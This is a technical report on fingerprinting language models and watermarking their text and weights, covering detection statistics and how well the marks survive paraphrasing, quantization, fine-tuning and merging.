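A developer can make a model easier to identify by teaching it a secret reply. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* introduced a simple version of this for text-generating models. The developer chooses a few strings of unusual characters as secret keys and trains the model to answer all of them with the same word. The experiments used the Japanese word for "hedgehog". If a suspect model later answers a key with that word, that is evidence of where the model came from.

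The training used at most 60 examples and took less than a minute for a model with 13 billion weights. The researchers fingerprinted eleven models and reported that fine-tuning erased none of the fingerprints. They also suggested that a trusted third party might need to hold the evidence to prevent a publisher from claiming a model it never made.

A company running a stolen model can easily spot strange keys and block them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ordinary English prompts as keys, each paired with a reply that makes sense but that the original model would seldom give. Training a model to give random replies to normal prompts damaged its general performance, but these replies did little harm. The team implanted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed. These fingerprints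 also survived ordinary instruction training better than earlier designs did.

Having thousands of fingerprints is useful because each may work only once. Showing one to a court or to the suspected model's owner reveals its key, and other companies can then filter it out. A developer can also give each business customer a differently marked copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to one of them. Customers might find ways around the marks by comparing copies, but a large number of fingerprints makes this harder.

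More fingerprints also reduce the risk of a false accusation. The method picks each secret reply at random from k candidates, so an unrelated model has at most a 1/k chance of matching it. If the developer checks M fingerprints and claims ownership when more than m match, Nasery and colleagues show that

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

If each reply has three candidates and half the fingerprints must match, checking 100 fingerprints limits the false positive rate to about 0.4 percent, and checking 1,000 limits it to about 10⁻²⁴.

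A developer has to add a fingerprint before releasing a model, because they cannot add one to copies that people have already downloaded. Tests of natural traits, however, also work on older models.

### One suspect and 100,000 candidates

A false positive rate of 1 percent may be acceptable for testing one suspected parent, but it is far too high for searching a repository. If an investigator compares a new model with 100,000 unrelated candidates and accepts any p-value below 0.01, about 1,000 of them will match by chance. To keep the chance of even one false match at 1 percent, the investigator has to lower the threshold to about 0.01 ÷ 100,000, or one in ten million.

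| Method | Strength of the evidence | Is it enough for 100,000 candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 99 shuffles | p = 0.01 at best | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, faster version | p below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for related pairs | Yes |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | p of 10⁻⁸ or less for most derivatives | Usually |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 percent false positives | No, about 1,000 false matches |
| Nasery and colleagues, half of 290 fingerprints matching | False positive rate of at most about 10⁻⁷ | Just |

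Stemma's threshold could be stricter, but its test collection contained only 672 unrelated pairs, too few to measure a false positive rate of one in ten million. If the true parent were among the 100,000 candidates, Stemma at its published threshold would probably find it, along with about a thousand wrong ones. The investigator could then compare the weights of the shortlisted models, if they were available.

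Nikolić and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons in their test. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with the permitted error rate divided by the number of comparisons remaining. With ten comparisons and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005, the next below about 0.0056, and so on. This reduces false matches that arise by chance, but it does not help when two unrelated models really do behave alike.

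### Merged, distilled and disguised models

A merged model has more than one parent, so a family tree that gives each model a single parent cannot represent it. Horwitz and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on identifying both parents. Testing parts of a model separately works better. Zhu and colleagues identified specific components that StripedHyena, a hybrid that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B, shares with that model. They used a similar approach on Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and identified which layers of the larger model Meta had probably kept. Merging may be more of a problem for implanted fingerprints, since Nasery and colleagues cite several researchers who propose merging models to remove such fingerprints.

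Whether a distilled model's teacher counts as its ancestor depends on the definition. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent if it starts from its own random weights, but Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related and include them in their test collection. Two sound tests could therefore disagree about the same model. The weight comparison is more relevant to a dispute about copied files, while the behavioral test is more useful for finding models that may have picked up another model's faults.

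A model's owner can hide its ancestry from the exact version of Zhu and colleagues' test by reordering the hidden units, without reducing the model's quality. The researchers therefore designed a second test. Many language models contain pairs of components whose units must be in the same order as each other for the model to work. The second test matches the hidden units of the two models separately for each component, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree.

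The revised test gave values close to zero for every related pair. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. To imitate an owner determined to hide a model's origin, the researchers retrained one of these layers from scratch in Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2. They did this separately for each of its 32 layers, and the test detected the relationship every time. However, they have no proof that the values are exact, and they cannot rule out that an untried disguise would defeat the test.

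Tests of a model's answers do less to guard against deliberate concealment. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that the owner has not adapted the model to evade their tests. Stemma draws its questions mainly from one public collection, so an owner could change how the model answers such questions. Zhang et al. advise against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues have some evidence that hiding a model's training history degrades the model. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results were also much worse at predicting text than the models they came from. But nobody had designed those derivatives to escape detection, so they provide little evidence about what a skilled owner could do.

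### A leaked model from Mistral

In January 2024 someone posted a model called Miqu-70B online, and users argued about whether it had leaked from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that it was an early model the company had built from Meta's Llama 2.

Zhu and colleagues later compared the weights of Miqu-70B and Llama 2 70B and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so separate training is not a realistic explanation. As a check, they compared Llama 2 with two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin 70B, and got p-values of 0.57 and 0.54, as expected for unrelated models.

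The test showed that the two models shared an origin, but it could not show which came first, who leaked the file, or whether Mistral had followed Meta's licence. Mensch had already said which came first, so Miqu-70B is a useful check of the method but an easy case. An owner who denied everything and kept the weights private would be harder to challenge.

Ancestry tests can also expose honest mistakes. Researchers often use Pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how models learn. According to its documentation, its developers trained it on data with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its memory instead matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

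## Watermarks added while text is generated

Investigators often have no suspect model to test, only a piece of text, such as a fraudster's message to a bank's customers. An output watermark can link a text of a few hundred tokens to a model, because whoever runs the model adds a pattern to the text as the model generates it.

### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 or more. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. A separate sampling program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

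Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The words "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, and readers seldom mind which. A watermark uses a secret key to influence many such small choices. It adds nothing to the text, and a reader sees only ordinary words.

### Red and green tokens

Many later watermarks build on the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each new token, the program combines the key with the preceding token to seed a random number generator. It uses the generator to put a share g of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The program then adds a fixed amount to every green token's score and samples as usual. The lists change at every step, but anyone with the key can reconstruct them from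 the text.

Adding 2 to a green token's score multiplies its odds against the red tokens by e², or about 7.4. If two words each have a 50 percent chance and only one is green, the green word's chance rises to 88 percent. The effect is much smaller when one word is nearly certain. Suppose "Obama" has a 99.9 percent chance of following "Barack" and is red. Even if every alternative is green, "Obama" still has a 99.3 percent chance.

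To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote the text without the key would hit the green list with about a share g of the tokens, just by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. In a 200-token text with g = 0.25, chance alone would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the text has 80 green tokens, z is (80 − 50) ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9. An unmarked text would score that high about once in two million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 30,000.

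The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. If 8 of 20 tokens are green, z is only about 1.5. At this share, a text needs at least 134 tokens to reach a z of 4.

Predictable text causes a similar problem. If half of the 200 tokens were so predictable that the watermark couldn't affect them, the expected number of green tokens would drop from 80 to 65, and z to about 2.4. Reaching 4 would then take 534 tokens, four times as many as before. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't affect the next word. Computer code also leaves few choices, except in places like comments.

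Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on news-like passages of about 200 tokens from a small language model, with half the vocabulary green. The detector found the mark in 98.4 percent of them. Most of the misses were predictable passages, typically ones where the model reproduced memorised text. When the researchers left out the most predictable quarter of the passages, the detector found the mark in all the rest.

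### Distortion-free watermarks

The red-green scheme changes how often the model uses particular words, even averaged over all possible keys. For example, if half the vocabulary is green and the scheme adds 2 to green scores, a word with a 90 percent chance and a single rival at 10 percent drops to an average chance of about 83 percent. A distortion-free watermark avoids this. *TTMark* (2026) defines a watermark as distortion-free if, averaged over the secret key, the probability of each next token is exactly what it would be without the watermark.

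Google's SynthID-Text can watermark text during generation through tournament sampling, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. For each round of the tournament, the key and the preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking value, such as 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher value advances, with ties settled at random. The winners meet in the next round, with new values, until one token remains. A tournament of 30 rounds would need about a billion candidates, so the software calculates the winner's probabilities directly.

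A single round with two candidates shows why the odds stay the same on average. Suppose word A has a 90 percent chance and word B has 10 percent. If A has the higher value, B wins only if both candidates are B, which happens 1 percent of the time, so A wins 99 percent of the time. If B has the higher value, A wins only if both candidates are A, which happens 81 percent of the time. These two cases are equally likely, so across them A wins 90 percent of the time on average. If the values are equal, A also wins 90 percent of the time.

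The detector recalculates the values of the tokens in a text and averages them. In unmarked text, about half the values from a round are 1. One round raises this to 62.5 percent where the model was choosing between two equally likely words, but only to 54.5 percent where the odds were 90 to 10. SynthID-Text therefore also works poorly on short or predictable text. It has a second mode that makes the mark stronger but is not distortion-free. This mode slightly reduces quality, according to Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*

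Google tested the distortion-free mode on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not, and compared how often users gave each kind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It found no statistically significant differences. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. The live test measured only whether users liked the answers. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on several publicly available models.

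A watermark that is distortion-free on average can still reduce variety, because a company may use one key for a long time. In Gumbel-max, an older distortion-free method, the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, limits how much of the randomness in each token choice the key can control. OpenAI calls this limit an entropy budget, where entropy measures how uncertain the next token is.

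### Who marks text in 2026

Gemini has watermarked its text since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 already had it by September 2026, according to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026). Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide and is adding it to older models.

OpenAI was slower to release a text watermark. In August 2024 it confirmed that it had one but had not released it, partly because getting around it was "trivial" (The Decoder, 2024). It also worried about harming people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. The company changed course in October 2026 because of European Union rules. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default in the EU.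 Businesses anywhere that use its models through the API can turn the watermark on.

Not everyone can check for these marks. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of errors, and Anthropic is testing its own with selected organisations. In October, Google opened a public website for identifying content from its own AI tools and those of some partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). A public detector lets more people check a text, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that an attacker could use it to test many slightly different versions of the same text.

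Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks don't identify the user, so the bank couldn't learn who the fraudster is from a positive result. They also can't distinguish a message the model wrote from one it heavily edited.

### Signed metadata and AI-text classifiers

Images and other files can carry a signed label, with or without a watermark. The usual standard for these labels is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Claude, for example, labels the image files it produces as made or processed by Claude. Anthropic signs the label cryptographically, much as a developer signs a model's manifest.

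A metadata label is separate from the content, and anyone can remove it. It also needs a file format that can store metadata, so it is lost when text is copied into an e-mail or a web form. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) therefore recommends both metadata and watermarks for general-purpose text generators. OpenAI already combines C2PA labels with SynthID watermarks on images.

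Products such as Pangram and GPTZero don't look for watermarks. They are classifiers that guess from a text's style whether AI wrote it, for instance by looking for phrases that chatbots overuse. They need no key and no cooperation from the model's developer, so they can examine text from any model, including one running on a private computer. But their error rates depend on how different AI writing is from human writing. Fairoze, Garg and Jha expect the errors to increase as models get better at imitating people, and note that the available classifiers come with no guaranteed accuracy. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that was deliberately added to the text, so statisticians can calculate how often that pattern should appear by chance.

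### Rewriting and forging

Robustness is a watermark's ability to survive edits to the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a strict version of their scheme, which never uses red tokens, should be hard to remove from a long text. In a 1,000-token passage, even an attacker who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way would leave a z-score of about 6.3.

Watermarks that companies can use without harming quality are weaker. At a target false positive rate of 1 percent, OpenAI's detector found textGrain in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, also gives OpenAI's results for edited passages of 400 tokens:

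| Words replaced with synonyms | Passages in which the detector found the mark |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Edits can weaken detection more than the number of changed words suggests, because each token also helps set the pattern for later ones. The original red-green scheme used one preceding token to set the pattern, but *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes versions that use several. If a scheme uses the preceding four, a token counts as evidence only when it and all four before it are unchanged. Randomly changing 10 percent of the tokens would leave 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of this evidence intact, and changing 25 percent would leave 24 percent.

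The entropy budget also comes with weaker detection in textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied texts of increasing length, measured as n tokens. In their model, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks in proportion to n^(−p), and the language model's uncertainty about each token shrinks in proportion to n^(−q). Detection is possible for Gumbel-max when 2p + q is below 1, but for the basic form of textGrain only when 2p + 2q is below 1. If q is 0.4, p must be below 0.3 for Gumbel-max and below 0.1 for textGrain, so textGrain needs more of the marked text to survive. The cause is how textGrain spreads its signal, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found another scheme with the same entropy cost that remains detectable where textGrain does not.

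Paraphrasing damages watermarks more than replacing individual words does. *VOW* (2026) tested several watermarks on text reworded by other language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and none remained reliably detectable. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed a SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had first found it. That experiment used a research toolkit's version of SynthID, which detected only about 20 percent of marked texts even before paraphrasing, so the result is weak evidence about Google's own system.

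The same version wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of unmarked texts, including a sentence commonly used for typing practice. Even with an error rate of 1 percent, a university that checked 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 100.

Puccetti warns that the most robust watermarks are open to forgery, because a person can change what a text says without removing the mark and so make a company's model appear responsible for harmful content. Changing two tokens is enough to reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the 200-token example above, this would remove at most four green tokens, because each change affects only that token and the next. At least 76 green tokens would remain, and z would still be above 4.2. Other forgers try to imitate the pattern without the key. Adding signed metadata doesn't fully solve the problem, since a forger can remove the metadata before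 editing the text.

### Why the marks are optional on a downloaded model

All these watermarks depend on the sampling program. Google and Anthropic run that program on computers they control, so a customer cannot turn the watermark off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use or write a sampling program that leaves it out.

Google has released SynthID-Text for open models through Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running them. According to Google's documentation, users turn the watermark on by passing a configuration to the function that generates text, and the model's output is unmarked if they leave it out. The hospital might mark its summaries with its own key so that staff could later tell which ones came from the model. A company that runs an open model for customers could also mark all the text it generates for them, because it controls the sampling.

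The fraudster can leave out the marking step. This takes no skill and, unlike paraphrasing, it takes no extra time and doesn't lower the quality of the text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that people can also avoid the watermarks on closed models by using a capable open model to produce good unmarked text. They conclude that a watermark for open models has to be in the weights, so that even ordinary sampling produces marked text.

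## Watermarks built into the weights

Gloaguen and colleagues define watermarking a model's weights as using a secret key to modify them before release. Text sampled from the model in the ordinary way then carries a mark that the developer can detect with the key. The watermark should be present in everything the model writes, whereas an implanted fingerprint appears only in reply to a secret prompt.

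The mark should also survive changes to the weights, a requirement that Gloaguen and colleagues call durability. They surveyed research papers and popular models on Hugging Face to identify common changes, and settled on quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. If a mark doesn't survive these, much of the text from open models will lack it even if nobody tries to remove it.

Forgery matters less for open models than for closed ones. Someone who wants harmful text with a genuine watermark can get the open model to write it, so a watermark doesn't show that the developer would have approved of the text.

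### Imitating a marked model

Watermark distillation, which Chenchen Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one way to put a watermark in a model's weights. The original model, called the teacher, generates text using a watermarking sampler, such as the red-green scheme. A copy of the model, called the student, learns to produce the same watermarked text without the sampler.

In the simpler version, the teacher writes a large amount of marked text and the student trains on it. In the other version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which researchers measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

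KL = Σ q(w) log(q(w) / p(w))

Here q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose two words are equally likely in the original model, and the watermark raises the green one to 88 percent. The divergence starts at about 0.33 and falls to zero once the student also gives the green word 88 percent.

The student has to learn which words are green in each context. If the list depends only on the preceding token, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 lists. If it depends on two tokens, there are 2.5 billion. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a student could hardly learn the two-token version. The detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another experiment, with a mark the student could learn, this figure was 99 percent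 for the teacher's text and 84 percent for the student's.

Part of the problem is that the detector still looks for the teacher's exact pattern, which the student has copied imperfectly. Xue and colleagues' method, OpenMark, trains the student together with a small network that selects which tokens to favour. The pattern can then shift towards one the student can learn, and the detector looks for the final pattern. This detector found the mark in 92 percent of texts at a 1 percent false positive rate.

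### Training the model and its detector together

In 2024, Xiaojun Xu and colleagues proposed a method that trains a language model and a detector together, using reinforcement learning and no teacher. The detector learns to give the model's text high scores and human text low ones, while the model is rewarded for text that the detector scores highly. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. In principle, training can produce any pattern that is easy to generate and recognise.

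Other researchers have struggled to make this work. Gloaguen and colleagues could not train the model to write well enough to include it in their tests, and Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, left it out because the mark was barely detectable under ordinary random sampling. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) detected the mark in 25 percent of texts from ordinary sampling, at a 1 percent false positive rate. The detection rate rose to 99 percent when the model always chose its most likely token, but then 58 percent of the three-token sequences in a typical text were repeats, compared with 3 percent under ordinary sampling. All three groups were testing a rival to their own work, but their results agree.

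### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) watermarks a model without training by adding a small random number to each entry of one weight matrix in a single layer. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and together they form the secret key, e. The developer keeps the key and the original weights, and releases the altered model.

To test a text, the developer first calculates how likely the original model would be to write it. Let v be the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It has one entry for each altered weight, showing how fast the log-probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. For small noise, the key changes the text's log-probability by about

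log p(text, marked model) − log p(text, original model) ≈ e·v

where e·v means multiplying each entry of e by the matching entry of v and adding the results. A text with a large positive e·v is one that the noise made more likely. The detector divides this by its typical size:

Z = e·v / (s|v|)

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a person wrote the text independently of the key. The gradient depends only on the text and the original weights, so v is fixed while e is random. Each term eᵢvᵢ in the sum is then normal with mean zero and variance s²vᵢ². The terms are independent, so their variances add up to s²|v|², and dividing the sum by s|v| gives a standard normal variable. This holds for any such text, so the calculation needs no assumptions about how people write. A threshold of Z = 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1 percent.

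Block and colleagues take the gradient at the original weights, before adding the noise. If they took it at the marked weights, v would depend on e, and the calculation would no longer hold.

The guarantee holds on average over all the keys the developer might have drawn. But the developer draws one key and uses it on every text, so the error rate for a particular kind of writing could be somewhat higher or lower. Zhao and colleagues used ten wrong keys to test text from a marked model and got false positive rates between 0.8 and 1.4 percent.

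Marked text pushes Z up because the noise multiplies the probability of each text by roughly exp(e·v), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If two continuations were equally likely in the original model, one with e·v = 0.5 and the other with e·v = −0.5, the marked model writes the first exp(1), or about 2.7, times as often as the second. It therefore writes the first 73 percent of the time, which raises the average of e·v from zero to 0.23. More generally, e·v averages zero over the original model's own text, and the noise raises that average by about the variance of e·v, which cannot be negative. A longer text contains more of these small shifts in probability, so it usually gives a higher Z.

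More noise makes the mark easier to detect but damages the model more. Zhao and colleagues proved that the expected KL divergence between the marked and original models is at most proportional to s² times the number of altered weights. In their tests on 200-token news passages, GaussMark detected 71 percent of texts from Llama 2 7B and 79 percent from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, at a 1 percent false positive rate. They measured quality by perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text poorly. The watermark raised it from 6.55 to 6.78 on Llama and from 4.92 to 5.16 on Qwen.

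Block and colleagues' formula also uses the prompt, which an investigator rarely has. Xue and colleagues consider this a serious practical limit. But Zhao and colleagues achieved the detection rates above without the prompt, and leaving it out doesn't affect the false positive guarantee.

### MarkTune

MarkTune, from December 2025, starts with a weaker version of GaussMark's noise and then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the mark. The model generates several continuations of a prompt, and the training program calculates Z for each one. It then adjusts the weights to make continuations with above-average Z more likely.

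Rewarding Z alone damages the text, so MarkTune also trains the model to predict human-written web pages. Zhao and colleagues tried the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, which is to keep the model close to its original version, but this conflicted with strengthening the watermark, which necessarily moves the model away from the original. At similar text quality, the variant with this safeguard detected 79.6 percent of texts from Qwen, hardly more than GaussMark's 78.8 percent.

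With the human text, detection rose to 96 percent on Qwen and 98 percent on Llama, again at a 1 percent false positive rate. Perplexity was 5.04 for Qwen and 6.75 for Llama, 2 to 3 percent higher than for the unmarked models. Training took about 8 hours for Qwen and 13.5 for Llama on four high-end graphics processors.

The detector is the same as GaussMark's, so GaussMark's false positive guarantee still applies. In one example, the original Qwen model and the marked one each continued a news report about the Dubai stock market. The original model's text had a Z of −0.65, while the marked model's had a Z of 4.51, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 300,000. Short texts are harder to detect, and only 41 percent of 50-token passages passed the 1 percent threshold.

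### OpenStamp

OpenStamp, from August 2026, puts a version of the red-green scheme into the model's last layer. This layer multiplies the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, by a matrix to get a score for each token. Bakshi and colleagues add a second matrix to it, which they build from three parts:

ΔW = G S P

P first transforms the internal state so that texts with similar meanings have similar states. S uses the result to choose a blend of 254 fixed green lists, and G raises the scores of the tokens on those lists. The developer adds the product of the three to the last layer before release, so users receive one ordinary-looking matrix.

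Because the choice of lists depends on meaning, the watermark tends to favour many of the same tokens in a paraphrase as in the original text. OpenStamp detected 91 percent of Llama 2 7B text that another language model had reworded, compared with 76 percent without P.

The detector compares how well the marked and original models predict the text, averaged over its T tokens:

score = (1/T) Σ log(p(token, marked model) / p(token, original model))

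Unlike Z, this score has no known distribution for human text. Its usual value depends on who or what wrote the text, so Bakshi and colleagues set the threshold using samples of unmarked writing. A threshold that gives 1 percent false positives on news articles could give a different rate on student essays. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) provides a guarantee for text written by the original model, but not for text by people or other models. For the original model's text, the chance that the total score reaches a threshold τ is at most exp(−τ), so a threshold of 4.6 limits false positives to about 1 percent.

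OpenStamp detected 99.8 percent of texts from Llama 2 7B and every text from Mistral 7B at a 1 percent false positive rate. Python code was harder to detect, as it is for other watermarks, but OpenStamp still detected 92 percent of code from Llama and 84 percent from Mistral at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Bakshi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks.

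They describe the loss of text quality as minimal, which seems to understate it, since perplexity rose by 15 to 48 percent on four other models. MarkTune's increase was much smaller, although the two teams used different models and settings.

The developer must never publish the original weights, because subtracting them from the released ones would reveal the pattern. The same subtraction would reveal GaussMark's key. Neither method can therefore protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public, and most of these experiments used such models as stand-ins.

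### How earlier marks held up

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama 2 7B with several methods, modified each watermarked model in various ways, and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens each time. Two of the methods distilled a watermark into the model, one from the red-green scheme and the other from a distortion-free scheme. Another, Unremovable, adds a fixed random amount to each token's score. They allowed 5 percent false positives, so their detection rates are higher than they would be with a 1 percent limit.

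| Change to the model | Distilled red-green | Distilled distortion-free | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98% | 77% | 99% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned | 100% | 79% | Not tested | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Adapter trained on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 14% | 94% | 86% |
| All weights fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% |
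| All weights fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |
| All weights fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |

With only 100 passages per test, differences of a few percentage points mean little. Unremovable adds a component that popular language models don't normally have, and anyone can switch it off. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore don't consider the method durable on current models, however well it scores.

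Quantization and pruning did little harm to the watermark, probably because both are designed to preserve the model's behavior, which includes the mark. The merging test is harsher than most real merges, because people usually merge models from the same family. All of those models would carry the mark if the developer had released only a marked version.

Fine-tuning reduced detection the most. After 500 steps on general web text, GaussMark's detection rate fell from 99 to 48 percent. If Z kept its usual spread, the fine-tuned model's rate would be about 23 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate.

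The reason is that most training text is unmarked, so learning to predict it teaches the model to drop the pattern. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on raw text, detection collapsed, but when they used marked text, the watermark survived. Shekhar and colleagues derived a formula for this effect:

change in average evidence per token ≈ Cov(d, r)

Here d is how much the watermark raises each token's score, r is how much the later modification raises it, and Cov is their covariance. The covariance is negative when the modification tends to lower the scores of tokens that the watermark raised. Fine-tuning on human text systematically lowers these tokens' scores, while rounding errors from quantization are unlikely to correlate with the watermark's secret pattern. The formula closely matched the average loss of watermark evidence that Shekhar and colleagues measured after fine-tuning.

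More training on marked text makes a distilled watermark more durable. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on a small model with GPT-2's design, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they detected the watermark in 81 percent of texts at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with 48 percent for the standard method. After the same number of steps on web text, the figures were 63 and 47 percent. Many texts still went undetected, and the extra training would be expensive for a large model.

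### How the newer marks compare

Bakshi and colleagues compared OpenStamp with three earlier methods on Llama 2 7B, at a 1 percent false positive rate. They quantized the models and also trained each one to follow instructions, a common step in turning a released model into a chatbot. They then tested the models' news-style passages and answers to instructions.

| Method | Unmodified | 8-bit quantization | Instruction-tuned, news | Instruction-tuned, answers |
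|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled red-green | 98.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 84.2% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Unremovable | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

The watermarks survived well in news text but weakened in the kind of writing the models had just learned to produce. Gloaguen and colleagues saw the same pattern after fine-tuning on mathematics. Fine-tuning a watermarked model on patient summaries could therefore weaken the watermark in the summaries the hospital generates, while leaving it intact in text the hospital never generates.

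OpenStamp also weakened when Bakshi and colleagues trained adapters on web text, though it remained easier to detect than the other three methods through 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. Shekhar and colleagues tested OpenStamp independently in November 2026 and got much worse results. They detected 86 to 95 percent of texts after 8-bit quantization or 30 percent pruning, but only 29 percent on one model and 12 percent on the other after 500 steps of adapter training.

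Text length probably explains part of the difference. Shekhar and colleagues used 64 tokens, while Bakshi and colleagues used 200. If each token contributes similar evidence, the signal in the longer texts is about 1.8 times as strong relative to chance variation. But many real messages, including those a fraudster might send to a bank's customers, are closer to 64 tokens.

Zhao and colleagues ran their own durability tests on MarkTune, using Qwen3-4B and a 1 percent false positive rate:

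| Change to the model | MarkTune detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 8-bit quantization | 75% |
| 20 percent of weights pruned | 84% |
| Equal merge with another model | 58% |
| Adapter trained on web text, 300 steps | 89% |
| Adapter trained on web text, 1,500 steps | 73% |

The loss from quantization is surprising, since GaussMark lost almost nothing in the comparison by Bakshi and colleagues. The smaller model might be the cause, or MarkTune's extra training might make the mark more sensitive to rounding. The adapter results look better than OpenStamp's in the test by Shekhar and colleagues, but they come from texts three times as long. Zhao and colleagues also trained at half the learning rate Bakshi and colleagues used, which changes the weights less at each step. They did not test MarkTune against fine-tuning of all the weights, which damaged earlier marks the most.

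OpenMark addresses durability more directly. During training, it estimates which changes to the weights would erase the watermark, then makes the model less sensitive to them. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, it detected the watermark in only 37 percent of texts at a 5 percent false positive rate, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method tested.

### Deliberate removal

Most of these experiments test the kinds of changes people make to a model for ordinary reasons. Zhao and colleagues and Bakshi and colleagues call their web-text fine-tuning an attack, but it is much like the training an honest developer might do. Someone trying to remove the mark can train for longer, combine several changes and accept some loss of quality. Survival rates under ordinary fine-tuning are therefore likely to overstate how well a mark would survive a determined attempt to remove it.

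Without the key, however, that person has no direct way to check whether the mark has gone. Training a clean model to copy a marked model's behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the mark. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked copy of Llama 2 7B to imitate a MarkTune version, they detected the watermark in 92 percent of the new model's texts.

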